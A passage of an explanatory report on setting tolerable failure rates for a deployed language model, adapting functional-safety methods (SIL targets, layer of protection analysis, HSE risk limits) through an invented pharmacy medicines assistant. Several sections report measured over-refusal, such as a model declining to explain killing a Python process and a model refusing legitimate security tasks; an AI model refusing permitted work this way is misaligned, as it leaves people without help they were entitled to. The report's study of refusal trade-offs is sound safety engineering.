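# Setting acceptable failure rates for a deployed language model

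## What counts as a failure, and how its rate is expressed

Companies, hospitals and public bodies now use language models, which are programs that produce text in reply to text, to serve customers and staff. These services can fail either by giving a response that could hurt someone or by turning away someone they should have helped. The operator has to decide how often to accept each kind of failure, and a rate that suits a pharmacy's advice line would be wrong for a tool that helps novelists. Engineers of chemical plants and railway signals set such rates by a method called functional safety, which starts from the ways a system can cause harm and ends with a maximum failure rate for each safeguard. Applying this method to a language model requires some terms, many of which have narrower meanings than in everyday speech.

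The examples below come from one invented service, a pharmacy chain's chat assistant that answers customers' questions about medicines. Its figures are illustrative.

### The deployer and its levers

The deployer is the organisation that puts a model into use in its own service, and the developer is the company that trained the model. The pharmacy chain is a deployer. Other documents use these terms differently. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published rules for how its models should behave, uses "developer" to mean a customer who builds on those models. The EU's AI Act, whose definitions appear on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, uses "deployer" much as this report does. But under the Act, anyone who has a system developed and puts it into service under their own name is also a "provider", so a chain that brands its assistant may be both.

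The deployer chooses the model, writes the system prompt (the standing instructions that precede every conversation), and decides which documents, such as patient leaflets, the service retrieves and shows to the model. It can add filters, which are separate programs that inspect requests or responses and block some. It also decides who may use the service and whether a pharmacist reads certain responses before they are sent. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, treats the model, prompt, retrieval, filters and permissions together as the configuration under assessment, so a failure rate applies to the whole configuration, and changing one part can invalidate the rate.

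A deployer can't control how a model was trained and inherits some faults from that training. Kim and Kumar (2026), in *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, note that safety training often makes a model refuse harmless prompts along with harmful ones. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) traces this to training examples that pair harmful requests with refusals, which teach the model to refuse when it sees harmless wording that those requests also contained. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, give an example from an older model, Llama 2, which declined to explain how to "kill a Python process" (a routine way to stop a program) because it could not help anyone harm a living being. Similarly, pharmacy customers often type "overdose" for innocent reasons.

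The developer also sets some rules that deployers cannot change. OpenAI, for example, lets its customers override many defaults but none of its "root" rules, which are mostly prohibitions. Developers usually know more than deployers about what a model gets wrong, and the law has begun to require them to share some of that knowledge. A July 2026 European Union amendment requires the original provider of an AI system to disclose known limitations and failure modes to a firm that takes over as provider of a high-risk version. The duty does not apply if the original provider had clearly specified that its system was not to become a high-risk one.

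The system prompt is the simplest control to change, but people can easily misread its effect. In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026) gave 13 models the same requests under different system prompts. They measured discriminability, which is how well a model's refusals separate unsafe requests from safe ones, and the criterion, which is how ready the model is to refuse any request. A lower criterion means the model refuses more readily. The average criterion was 0.302 under prompts that stressed refusing and 0.553 under prompts that stressed answering, and the shift went the same way in every model. Discriminability changed much less and depended mainly on the model.

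A model with a discriminability of 2.4, about the average in that experiment, refuses roughly 74% of unsafe requests and 4% of safe ones at the first criterion (0.553). At the second, it refuses 82% and 7%. Each such setting is called an operating point, and it fixes both rates together. A stricter prompt moves a service from one operating point to another, while a model with higher discriminability makes better pairs of rates possible. The evidence for the newest models is limited, because Gupta and Tanwisuth tested three frontier models on only 28 to 30 requests each.

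Retrieved documents can have side effects too. *What the LLM Should Not Say* (2026) tested an assistant for brain-wave recordings and found that the fullest set of background documents produced the most accurate answers but a marginally lower rate of safe ones than a shorter set. One proposed explanation is that the extra warnings made the model refuse too often. This is a single narrow study, but a deployer that responds to every incident by adding another caution to the prompt should at least measure the effect on the refusal rate.

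### Harmful output and over-refusal

A harmful output is a response that can contribute to injury, loss or a rights violation in the setting where the user receives it, including by leaving out something vital. Over-refusal occurs when the service should have answered a request but refused it, blocked the response, or emptied the response of content.

A harmless request can still produce harmful output. OpenAI distinguishes harm caused by following bad instructions from "execution errors", in which the model understands a legitimate task but gets it wrong. Its example is an incorrect medication dosage. The pharmacy is mainly worried about execution errors, and a benchmark made up of requests for weapons and hate speech will reveal little about them.

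Suppose a customer asks the medicines assistant for the maximum daily dose of paracetamol, a common painkiller. This is an ordinary question, and a good response gives the correct adult figure and warns that many cold remedies contain the same drug. A refusal is an over-refusal, and it isn't safe either, because the customer may guess. A figure that is too high is a harmful output. The right figure without the warning is also a harmful output if the customer has just mentioned taking a cold remedy.

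The good response, word for word, would be harmful on a crisis line where the user has been describing a wish to die, because the user could treat the dose as a threshold to exceed. In a fiction-writing tool, it matters little whether a nurse in the story quotes the dose correctly, and a refusal is merely annoying. Participants in a US National Science Foundation workshop agreed that the same action can be a minor inconvenience in one context and a catastrophic failure in another (*Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI*, 2025).

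A deployer therefore has to write down the setting before it can count failures. In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, Khlaaf (2023) adapts the operational design domain from self-driving cars for this purpose. It is a written description of the users, tasks and conditions for which a system is meant to work. Khlaaf argues that without one, nobody can assess the risk of a general-purpose model, because it has too many possible applications and so too many possible harms.

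Some responses neither answer nor refuse, such as asking how old the patient is before giving a dose. Gupta and Tanwisuth note that standard evaluations often score such clarifying questions as refusals. In a pharmacy they are often the best available response, so a deployer that counts them as over-refusals will penalise its assistant for good practice.

### From hazard to rate

A hazard is a condition of the system that can lead to harm. For example, the assistant overstating a maximum dose is a hazard, and the harm it can lead to is liver damage. The harm may not occur, since the customer may take only one tablet. Severity is how bad the harm would be. Risk combines severity with probability, both in Khlaaf's usage and in the AI Act's.

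A failure probability of 1 in 1,000 can be interpreted only if the unit being counted is known. For safety, the most useful unit is the demand, which is one occasion when the system must behave safely to prevent harm to people, such as a conversation that asks for a drug dose. Writers on software reliability often use the word more broadly. In *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026), for instance, a demand is any single complete input to the workflow. The phrase "hazardous demand" makes it clear that the narrower sense is meant.

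Say the medicines assistant holds 1,000,000 conversations a year, that 2% of them are hazardous demands, and that it fails on 1 hazardous demand in 1,000. Then

1,000,000 × 0.02 × 0.001 = 20 failures a year.

The figures in the remaining units also assume five responses per conversation and four conversations per user. The per-user figure further assumes that no user has more than one failure.

| Unit | Number in a year | The same 20 failures |
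|---|---|---|
| Hazardous demand | 20,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| User | 250,000 | 1 in 12,500 |
| Conversation | 1,000,000 | 1 in 50,000 |
| Response | 5,000,000 | 1 in 250,000 |
| Year | 1 | 20 |

Every row describes the same service and the same twenty people. The last two rates look far more reassuring than the first, but a deployer can improve them without making anyone safer. If the chain adds a feature for checking shop opening hours and the number of conversations doubles, the rate per conversation halves to 1 in 100,000, although there are still twenty failures. The rate per hazardous demand is harder to improve this way, and it describes how well the safeguards work. The yearly count is what matters to the public, and it rises as the business grows, even if the safeguards work just as well.

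The two kinds of failure also have different denominators. Al Hasan and Biswas divide over-refusals by the number of benign prompts and harmful responses by the number of toxic ones. On one benchmark, a small model, DeepSeek-R1-7B, over-refused 0.26% of benign prompts and responded harmfully to 29.71% of toxic ones. Adding or averaging those percentages would be meaningless. If 1 in 1,000 conversations in a service contained a toxic prompt like those in the benchmark, the model would give about 3 harmful responses per 10,000 conversations.

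### Whose use, and who judges

The 2% in the example depends on an operational profile, the probability distribution of the demands a service receives in actual use. Zhao writes the probability of failure on demand as a sum, over all demands, of the probability that each one occurs times 1 if the system fails on it or 0 if it does not. A language model can answer the same question differently on different days, so the sum for the assistant uses the probability of failure on each demand instead of 1 or 0.

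Suppose 90% of the hazardous demands concern doses for adults, where the assistant fails 0.05% of the time, and 10% concern doses for children, where it fails 0.55% of the time. The overall failure rate is 0.9 × 0.0005 + 0.1 × 0.0055 = 0.001, or 1 in 1,000. Then the chain advertises the service to parents, and children's doses rise to 30% of hazardous demands. The failure rate doubles to 0.002, although the model is unchanged.

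Measured scores vary at least as much as these invented ones. Zhao reports an evaluation in which GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one set of reading-comprehension questions and 55.2% on another. A user whose questions are nine-tenths the first kind would see about 87% correct answers, and a user with the opposite mix about 59%. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) similarly notes that a vendor may care about reliability across all domains, while a Python developer may care only about Python. A developer's published failure rate applies to the developer's mix of questions, which differs from the pharmacy's.

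The profile describes ordinary use, but an attacker looks for inputs that fail and repeats them, so averages over ordinary use do not bound what an attacker can achieve. Engineers therefore distinguish reliability, safety and security. Reliability is the steady delivery of the required service under stated conditions. Safety is freedom from intolerable harm. Security is the protection of a system and its assets against threats, including deliberate ones. An assistant that gets opening hours wrong every day is unreliable but safe. Zhao warns that a low average failure rate does not by itself establish safety or security.

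A judge must also decide whether each recorded response was a failure. The judge can be a person, a rule or, very often, another language model. Al Hasan and Biswas had two models judge the same responses. On one benchmark, the judges put Llama-3.1-8B's over-refusal rate at 8.61% and 8.71%. For harmful responses from that model, their rates were 0.11% and 1.12%. They disagreed mostly about partial responses, such as some help with a disclaimer. Human checks do not remove the doubt, since one human rater in Gupta and Tanwisuth's experiment checked 105 responses and agreed with the automated label on only 72. A tenfold gap between judges is as large as the difference in failure rate that safety engineers use to separate grades of equipment, so a target means little without a named judge and a written rubric.

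### Why not zero

Blocking every response would keep a model from ever causing harm, but would also refuse every customer. For a model that can produce any finite string of text, *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) proves that a filter can block everything forbidden and still pass everything permitted only if some algorithm can decide, for every string, whether it breaks the policy. A perfect filter would itself be that algorithm. No such algorithm exists for idealised policies that depend on whether a statement is true, or on what a program does when someone runs it. Any filter that catches every violation of such a policy must therefore block infinitely many permitted outputs.

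The theorem counts strings, though, and customers do not send strings at random. Amer and colleagues state that it sets no minimum on the average error rate, and in principle it does not apply to a service that caps the length of its responses. The practical case against a zero failure rate rests on measurement. In *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering*, Dutt (2026) increased the computation used for filtering and found that the estimated rate of harmful output fell, then levelled off above zero. In *CyberDualEval* (2026), a test of computer-security requests, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 refused every risky request in a 50-task subset but correctly helped with only 53.4% of the legitimate ones, and with even fewer when users explained their purpose.

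Reducing harmful responses does not always mean refusing more benign prompts. Al Hasan and Biswas recorded no harmful responses from Qwen-2.5-32B on a benchmark where it over-refused 0.17% of benign prompts, and the two failure rates were almost uncorrelated across their 21 models. Choosing a better model can therefore lower both. But the absence of failures on a fixed list of prompts is weak evidence about a million conversations with the public, and statistical testing is needed to determine how weak. Amer and colleagues recommend writing the requirement as a tolerated error rate, under a stated pattern of use and against a stated adversary. This gives a pharmacy something to design and test against, which a requirement of "never" does not.

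### One number for all harms

A single tolerated failure rate can hide an increase in serious failures. Suppose the assistant fails twenty times a year, and nineteen of those failures lead at worst to an upset stomach while one could put a customer in hospital. A new filter cuts the minor failures to nine but lets the serious ones rise to two. The overall failure rate falls by 45%, from twenty a year to eleven, even though twice as many customers are at risk of going to hospital.

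Zhao proposes that assessors grade outcomes by severity and attach the requirement to a grade, for example to failures of "severity 3 or higher" per conversation. The AI Act's definition of a serious incident, which includes death and serious harm to a person's health, is a natural choice for the top grade. An average failure rate can also hide higher rates in some groups. Airavata, a 7-billion-parameter model from India, responded harmfully to 4.22% of the toxic prompts in one of Al Hasan and Biswas's benchmarks, but to 8.99% of those aimed at people with mental disabilities. For the medicines assistant, the groups to watch are small children, pregnant women and people with failing kidneys. They make up a small share of the conversations, so even a high failure rate among them barely changes the overall rate.

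## How functional safety derives an integrity target from a hazard analysis

Functional safety gives each hazard its own failure target. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publishes the general standard, IEC 61508, which several industries have adapted, including the process industries (IEC 61511) and carmakers (ISO 26262). The current edition of IEC 61508 dates from 2010. Voting on the next one closed on 13 November 2026, according to IEC (2026), and the 61508 Association's *Standards Development* page gives early 2027 as the likely publication date. IEC notes that the part illustrating how to set a target changes only in its references and its alignment with the other parts. Worked examples from the past two decades are therefore still good guides to the method.

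### The calculation

The method begins with equipment that can cause harm, such as a fuel tank, and the ordinary controls that run it. A team looks for hazards, often in a hazard and operability study. In such a study, the team imagines departures from normal operation for each part of the process, such as the fuel level rising too high, and lists their possible causes and consequences.

Foord, Gulland and colleagues (2004), in *Applying the Latest Standard for Functional Safety*, set out the steps that turn one of these hazards into a target. The team estimates how often the hazard would cause harm with only the ordinary controls in place. It then decides how often it could tolerate that harm, which depends on law, industry practice and what society accepts. If the estimate is higher than the tolerable figure, the team divides one by the other:

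risk reduction factor = unprotected frequency / tolerable frequency

Other safeguards, such as relief valves, supply part of this factor, and the safety function has to supply the rest. The largest failure probability the function may have follows from its own share of the factor:

probability of failure on demand = 1 / risk reduction factor

Suppose a pressure vessel without protection would burst once in 50 years, and its owner could tolerate one burst in 100,000 years. The required risk reduction factor is 0.02 / 0.00001 = 2,000. A relief valve that fails on 1 demand in 100 supplies a factor of 100. An automatic shutdown must supply the remaining factor of 20, so it may fail on at most 1 demand in 20. This calculation assumes that the valve and the shutdown fail independently. A shared cause of failure would make the true risk higher.

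The safety integrity level (SIL) is the band that contains the target. The shutdown's target of 0.05 puts it in SIL 1.

| SIL | Low demand: probability of failure on demand | Risk reduction factor | High demand or continuous use: dangerous failures per hour | Approximate years between dangerous failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10 to 100 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 10 to 100 |
| 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 100 to 1,000 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 100 to 1,000 |
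| 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 1,000 to 10,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 1,000 to 10,000 |
| 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10,000 to 100,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 10,000 to 100,000 |

The standard contains only the probabilities and the hourly rates. Foord and colleagues add the other two columns because engineers find them easier to work with. Only dangerous failures, those that leave people without protection, count against the SIL. A needless plant shutdown is also a failure, and may be expensive, but it does not count.

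### Low demand and high demand

The table needs two scales because some safety functions act only in an emergency and others work all the time. Foord and colleagues explain the difference with a car. An airbag is needed only in a crash, so the injury rate depends on how often the car crashes and on the probability that the airbag then fails. Steering is in constant use, and an accident follows soon after it fails, so the accident rate is the rate at which steering fails. The standards separate the two kinds of function at one demand a year. A function's SIL refers to a probability of failure below that threshold and to an hourly failure rate above it.

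The per-demand and per-hour scales for safety integrity levels (SILs) agree at one demand a year, the dividing line between them. A function that faces one demand a year and fails on 1 in 100 demands will fail dangerously once in 100 years. A year has roughly 10,000 hours, so that is about once in a million hours. The border between SIL 1 and SIL 2 is 1 failure in 100 demands on the first scale and one dangerous failure in a million hours on the second.

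Testing matters as much as build quality for standby equipment. A shutdown valve can seize without anyone noticing until the next test or emergency. If the valve fails λ times a year on average and engineers test it every T years, a fault goes unnoticed for an average of T/2 years, so the probability of failure on demand is about λT/2.

Foord and colleagues apply this formula to a function that fails once in 50 years and guards against two hazards, one arising about every two weeks and the other once in ten years. Against the frequent hazard, one failure in 50 years is SIL 1. But each frequent demand also tests the equipment, so it is tested every 0.04 years. Its probability of failing when the rare hazard arises is therefore 0.04 / (2 × 50) = 0.0004, which is SIL 3. The same equipment can have two SILs because a SIL describes how well a function guards against a particular hazard.

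Even specialists confuse failures per hour with the probability of failure per demand. In *Understanding the Use, Misuse and Abuse of Safety Integrity Levels*, Redmill (2000) considers a plant that fails dangerously 0.01 times an hour when the tolerable rate is 10⁻⁹ an hour. He concludes that the protection system may fail 10⁻⁷ times an hour, which would be SIL 2. But dividing one hourly rate by another gives a probability, and a failure probability of 10⁻⁷ per demand is a hundred times stricter than the strictest figure in SIL 4.

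A deployer could easily make a similar mistake. The medicines assistant's illustrative failure rate, 1 in 1,000 hazardous demands, looks like SIL 2 on the per-demand scale. But the assistant faces 20,000 such demands a year, so it belongs on the hourly scale. There, 20 failures a year is about 0.0023 an hour, more than 200 times the upper limit for SIL 1.

### A tank overfill, layer by layer

In December 2005 a petrol tank overflowed at Buncefield, a fuel terminal in the UK, and the vapour exploded. A task force then told British fuel sites to assess systematically how reliable their overfill protection had to be. The recommended method was layer of protection analysis (LOPA), which the Center for Chemical Process Safety and several companies, including Dow, had developed in the 1990s. In a LOPA, analysts list the events that could start an accident, multiply the frequency of each by the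 failure probabilities of the safeguards that could stop it from causing the accident, add the results, and compare the total with the tolerable frequency.

Chambers (2020), in *Comparison of a single initiating event verses a multiple initiating event approach*, analyses a fictitious terminal modelled on Buncefield. The figures are typical of LOPA studies that Chambers reviewed for the Health and Safety Executive, Britain's national safety regulator. Neither Chambers nor the regulator endorses the figures for use elsewhere.

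The terminal fills tanks from ships 50 times a year, and each fill takes 24 hours. An operator opens the valves to the wrong tank on 1 fill in 200, which gives 50 × 0.005 = 0.25 errors a year. Chambers uses the same rate for miscalculating the free space in a tank and for a ship sending too much fuel. The level gauge sticks or reads low 0.1 times a year, and the tank's inlet valve fails to close 0.02 times a year. These equipment faults can cause an overfill only while a tank is filling, which is 50 × 24 / 8,760 = 0.137 of the year.

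Most overfills would not end in an explosion. The example assumes that a large vapour cloud forms only in calm weather, which the site has 3% of the time, and that the cloud has an 80% chance of igniting. People are always within range.

The terminal already has three protection layers: a high-level alarm to which an operator responds, a separate level check by a second operator, and an automatic trip that shuts off the flow. The analysis assumes that each fails 1 time in 10. *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites* (2009), written after Buncefield by specialists from industry and the regulator, sets rules for when a site may count a layer. The layer must be able to prevent the accident on its own, it must be independent of the other layers and of the event that started the danger, and the site must be able to audit it. A sensor with an alarm is not a complete layer, because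 someone must also know what to do and have a working valve to close. A site can claim at most a tenfold risk reduction from automatic protection that does not comply with IEC 61511.

The independence rule removes the alarm's credit in two cases, so its failure probability in those rows is 1. If the gauge has stuck, an alarm that reads from it will stay silent. If the inlet valve won't close, an operator who hears the alarm can't use that valve to stop the flow.

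| Initiating event | Times a year | Share of the year at risk | Probability that the alarm layer fails | Explosions a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gauge sticks or reads low | 0.1 | 0.137 | 1 | 3.29 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Wrong tank | 0.25 | already counted | 0.1 | 6.00 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Free space miscalculated | 0.25 | already counted | 0.1 | 6.00 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Ship sends too much | 0.25 | already counted | 0.1 | 6.00 × 10⁻⁶ |
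| Inlet valve fails to close | 0.02 | 0.137 | 1 | 6.58 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Total | | | | 2.19 × 10⁻⁵ |

Each figure in the last column also includes the factors that all five rows share, which are ignition (0.8), calm weather (0.03), the second operator's check (0.1) and the automatic trip (0.1). Their product is 0.00024.

Without its existing protection layers, the terminal would have an explosion about once in 54 years. Those layers reduce the frequency by a factor of about 840, to 2.19 × 10⁻⁵ a year. Chambers sets the tolerable frequency at 10⁻⁷ a year because an explosion could kill people outside the site. The terminal therefore needs a further safety function that reduces the risk by a factor of 2.19 × 10⁻⁵ / 10⁻⁷ = 219. The function's probability of failure on demand must be no more than 0.00456, which is SIL 2.

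Chambers's main concern is the total frequency of explosions from all initiating events. Some analysts examine each event separately and design the safety function for the worst one. The worst single event here causes 6.00 × 10⁻⁶ explosions a year and requires a risk reduction factor of only 60, which is SIL 1. A function built to that figure would leave 3.7 × 10⁻⁷ explosions a year from all events combined, nearly four times the tolerable frequency. The medicines assistant has the same problem, since a wrong dose can come from an outdated leaflet or a misread question, and the customer bears the combined risk of both.

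A few inputs largely determine the required SIL. If the second operator's check provided no protection, the total would rise tenfold and the new function would have to meet SIL 3. It would also have to meet SIL 3 if the allowance for calm weather were left out. Foord and colleagues warn that the starting frequencies are hard to estimate without excellent records of past incidents. They add that even a good quantitative assessment gives no absolute measure of the remaining risk.

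Sometimes the target is too strict for any one safety function to meet comfortably. Foord and colleagues describe a study of a gas compressor where, in the worst case, an explosion would occur 0.01 times a year, compared with a target of 10⁻⁷. The safety function would have needed a failure probability of 10⁻⁵, at the strictest end of SIL 4. They say a requirement of SIL 3 or SIL 4 may mean the plant relies too heavily on its last safeguard, and advise engineers to reconsider the basic design and the other layers of protection.

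### Risk graphs and automotive classes

A LOPA takes time, and a large plant can have hundreds of functions to assess. A risk graph is quicker. It is a decision tree that leads from a few rough judgements about a hazard to a SIL. Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Extension to Chapter 2. SIL Allocation and Allocation Methods*, describe a version for the process industry with four judgements:

- consequence, from minor injury to more than one death
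- exposure, meaning whether people are in the danger zone for more or less than 10% of the time
- whether those people would have a realistic chance to escape
- how often the hazardous event would occur without the new function.

The cell at the end of the path contains a SIL, a note that the hazard needs no special safety function, or the letter "b", which means that a single safety function is not enough.

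The cells are only as good as their calibration, which ties them to the frequencies of harm that a company or regulator tolerates. Lundteigen and Rausand give the formula for each cell:

maximum probability of failure on demand = tolerable frequency / (F × P × W)

F is the probability that someone is present, P is the probability that they cannot escape, and W is the frequency of the hazardous event. Take a hazard in the worst consequence category, with a tolerable frequency of 10⁻⁶ a year. If someone is always present, escape is impossible and the event occurs up to 0.1 times a year, the result is 10⁻⁶ / (1 × 1 × 0.1) = 10⁻⁵. The calibrated graph has "b" in that cell, but the uncalibrated graph has SIL 4, so a company that copied the uncalibrated graph would accept a single safety function where its own criteria required more.

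A risk graph uses the LOPA calculation with the inputs rounded to broad categories, which can cause problems. Lundteigen and Rausand report that some paths lead to a stricter part of the graph even though the event is less severe. Foord and colleagues recommend risk graphs for quickly sorting through many functions, but consider them too coarse where an accident could injure one person or kill many. *On the Use of LOPA and Risk Graphs for SIL Determination* (2014) notes that a risk graph can serve as a first pass before a LOPA, but that engineers still widely use it alone.

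Carmakers using ISO 26262 similarly rate each hazard by its severity (how badly people could be hurt), exposure (how much of the time a car is in a situation where the fault would matter), and controllability (how likely a typical driver is to prevent the injury). These ratings determine an Automotive Safety Integrity Level from A to D, or "QM" (quality management) if ordinary quality control is enough. Losing braking on all wheels is a level D hazard, while losing it on the rear wheels alone is level C. Brake lights are typically level B and tail lights level A.

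ISO 26262 assigns the automotive level as a class rather than calculating it from a tolerable frequency, and has no official conversion to SILs. Redmill describes an earlier British guideline for vehicle software, from 1994, that relied on controllability alone. Its scale ran from 0, for a fault that is only a nuisance, to 4, for one that leaves the car uncontrollable. The guideline described the acceptable failure rate for level 4 as "extremely improbable" and gave no figure, because nobody could measure such low software failure rates with confidence.

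### Random and systematic faults

The calculations above work best for parts that wear out. A pump or sensor has what engineers call random failures, which happen at unpredictable moments but at a fairly stable rate across thousands of similar parts. A systematic fault is a mistake in the specification or design, so it is in every copy from the start and causes a failure whenever certain conditions arise. Software doesn't wear out, so all its faults are systematic, and Redmill concludes that engineers cannot calculate its reliability by adding up component failure rates.

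Testing can't practically verify the failure rates that safety integrity levels (SILs) require. According to Redmill, the practical limit is showing that a system fails dangerously no more than once in 10,000 hours. The hourly scale for SIL 1, the lowest level, starts at one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours.

For software, IEC 61508 therefore uses the level mainly to prescribe how carefully developers must work. SIL 1 requires sound basic practice, including a documented and repeatable process, thorough checking, and independent assessment. Higher levels add rigour. The standard lists techniques that it recommends or highly recommends at each level, such as testing each module separately, analysing code without running it, and formally proving properties of a program. The software part also requires developers to specify the software's "systematic capability" (IEC, 2010), a grade of confidence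 that it is free from systematic faults. According to IEC, the third edition more clearly separates the SIL a function requires from the systematic capability a product has achieved.

The new edition also addresses AI to a limited extent, sorting AI software into three technology classes by how well existing safety methods suit it. The draft scope in BSI's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* covers class I, and covers class II together with extra requirements from ISO/IEC TS 22440. Its only provision for class III is that SILs can apply to the hardware that runs the software. Hardware reliability would be little evidence that a medicines assistant gives the right dose.

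### Do the prescribed techniques deliver the rate?

The UK's safety regulator introduced integrity levels for programmable systems because engineers thought they could not assign probabilities to software failures. IEC 61508 later attached failure rates to the same levels. *SILs and Software* (Bishop, 2005) argues that this link has no technical basis. Nobody has shown that the techniques prescribed for a level produce software that meets its failure rate, yet developers who follow the techniques often claim that their software meets it.

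Bishop tests the link with a formula for the worst failure rate that software could have after a period of testing. A fault that triggers often will probably show up in testing, and developers will fix it. A fault that triggers very rarely will probably survive, but will then cause few failures. The most troublesome faults lie in between. If a fault triggers φ times an hour, it survives T hours of testing with probability e^(−φT), so its expected contribution to the later failure rate is φe^(−φT). This is largest when φ = 1/T, where it equals 1/(eT). For N remaining faults, the failure rate is therefore at most

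N / (eT)

where e is about 2.718. The formula assumes that the software faces the same operational profile in testing and in use, and that developers fix each fault after its first failure.

Bishop applied it to an anonymised safety-related system built by a SIL 1 process. The system had 200,000 lines of new code, and its developers had found 800 faults, 25 of them dangerous. Bishop estimated from the trend that one or two dangerous faults remained. Final testing lasted 1,060 hours. With two faults, the predicted average time between dangerous failures is 2.718 × 1,060 / 2 = 1,440 hours, and with one fault it is 2,880 hours. The SIL 1 band starts at 100,000 hours, so the prediction fell short by a factor of about 35 to 70.

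These are worst-case figures, and the system did better in practice, running for 3,000 hours without a dangerous failure. But Bishop thinks the true rate would be at most about ten times better than the worst case, or no more than 28,800 hours between failures. Another estimate, which Bishop admits rests on an unjustified assumption, gives 14,000 hours. The system was safe enough to use only because other safeguards limited the effects of its failures. These figures come from one project, although Bishop describes its data as fairly typical of SIL 1 developments.

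A stronger objection to the technique tables is that they choose techniques by level and ignore the size of the program. With the same process, Bishop expects a program of 10,000 lines to have an average of about 0.05 dangerous faults left. The SIL 1 rate permits about 0.27 after 10,000 hours of testing, so the small program would probably qualify. Techniques that meet the target in a small program can therefore miss it badly in a larger one.

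Bishop still sees some merit in the levels. Under the same formula, moving up one level requires a tenth as many dangerous faults, which partly justifies the extra work the standard requires. It is hard to determine how much that work reduces the number of faults.

### Misuse, and what the levels are good for

The first misuse on Redmill's list is labelling a product with a SIL. Suppliers advertise a "SIL 3 pump", for example, but a SIL describes a function that protects against a hazard in a particular system, and a pump on its own has no hazard analysis behind it. A company that sells a filter for language models could make the same kind of claim, but a pharmacy using the filter would still have to work out what it had to prevent and how often.

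Another error is circular reasoning, in which a developer follows the process for SIL 2 because a customer requires it, then announces that the system is SIL 2. Redmill, drawing on a paper by Hamilton and Rees, argues that following the process produces evidence and raises confidence but seldom proves that the system meets the target. Some suppliers instead calculate an optimistic failure rate and claim a SIL without following the process at all.

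Redmill also heard an engineer say, about IEC 61508, that "two SIL 2s make a SIL 3". He found no such allowance in that standard. A UK defence standard did allow developers to combine lower-level components into a higher-level function, but only under strict rules that included independence.

People who concentrate on the level can also overlook dangers the safety system itself creates. A fire-suppression system that goes off by mistake can suffocate the people in a room. The level may even measure the wrong quality. Redmill gives the example of an air traffic control system that crashed during a routine test after a momentary loss of power and took about an hour to restart. Controllers needed a system that could recover quickly, and a target for dangerous failures would not have ensured that.

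Redmill still defends SILs as useful, though not indispensable. An engineer can write "no more than 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures an hour" in a specification and leave out the SIL, because the hazard analysis produces the number before anyone looks up the level. The analysis is needed with or without the label, and it shows engineers where failure would do the most damage. Foord and colleagues report that on a fairly typical offshore gas platform with 300 functions, one needed SIL 2, 18 needed SIL 1, and the other 281 needed no SIL, so the engineers could concentrate their most demanding work on 19 functions.

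## Choosing how much harm is tolerable

Chambers's fuel terminal needed a SIL 2 safety function because Chambers set the tolerable frequency of an explosion at 10⁻⁷ a year. At 10⁻⁶, the same tanks and alarms would have needed a further risk reduction factor of only 22, which is SIL 1. A tolerable frequency is a judgement about what people should have to live with, so inspecting the plant could not show which figure was right. A deployer has to make that judgement before calculating a target for a language model. It can borrow fixed limits from another industry, compare the service with whatever it replaces, weigh costs against benefits, or look for a limit an authority has already set.

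### Fixed limits with a duty to do better

In 1986 the report of a public inquiry into Sizewell B, a planned British nuclear power station, recommended that the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) publish the levels of risk it considered tolerable. HSE did so, and the revised version, *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1992), distinguishes tolerating a risk from accepting it. People accept a risk if they are willing to take it more or less as it stands. They tolerate a risk if they put up with it for a benefit, on the understanding that somebody is controlling it and will reduce it further when possible.

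HSE therefore divides risks into three regions. It does not accept any risk in the top region. In the bottom region, an operator must keep up its existing precautions but need not add more. In the middle region, the operator must make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), taking into account the benefits of the activity and the cost of further safeguards.

| Yearly risk of death to one person | What HSE concludes | A risk of similar size |
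|---|---|---|
| Above 1 in 1,000 | Intolerable for workers, apart from a few exceptional groups | Working in the riskier jobs in mining |
| Above 1 in 10,000 | Intolerable for a member of the public living near a large plant | Dying in a traffic accident |
| Below 1 in 1,000,000 | Broadly acceptable for anyone | Being electrocuted at home |

HSE based these figures on risks that people already ran. The highest risk that any large group of British workers ordinarily accepted was about 1 in 1,000, and only fishermen and some small groups, such as divers and helicopter pilots, exceeded it. HSE then reasoned that the limit for the public should be at least ten times lower.

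Feasibility also influenced the limits. Michael Barnes, who led a later inquiry into the Hinkley Point nuclear station, proposed 1 in 100,000 for the public. HSE kept 1 in 10,000 as the general limit but adopted Barnes's figure as a benchmark for new nuclear stations, partly because a new station could achieve it. Achievable safety changes much faster for language models than for power stations. Under an ALARP duty, a deployer whose service met its limit last year might have to make the service safer this year if a safer model has become available at the same price.

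Barnes also proposed a limit on the average risk to workers at a plant, but HSE declined to adopt it as a standard. The average depends on whether the plant counts temporary staff and people who never work with radiation. A failure rate per conversation can likewise be lowered by counting conversations in which the failure was unlikely to occur.

The limits cover only death, so they are relevant to the medicines assistant, which could kill someone by overstating a dose, but barely apply to a fiction-writing tool, where the likely harms are offensive text or wasted time. HSE also warns that one hazard can be less tolerable than another with the same probability of death, and mentions a suggestion that people more readily tolerate sudden electrocution at home than something insidious like poisoning. A pharmacy might therefore need a stricter limit than the table implies.

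### How companies misapply the limits

Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues (2018), in *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied*, describe mistakes they have seen as consultants to hazardous industrial sites. A person's yearly risk is the sum of the risks from all the hazards they face, but an analyst usually studies one accident at a time. If the analyst compares that accident with the full yearly limit, it can use up the whole limit and leave no room for the other hazards.

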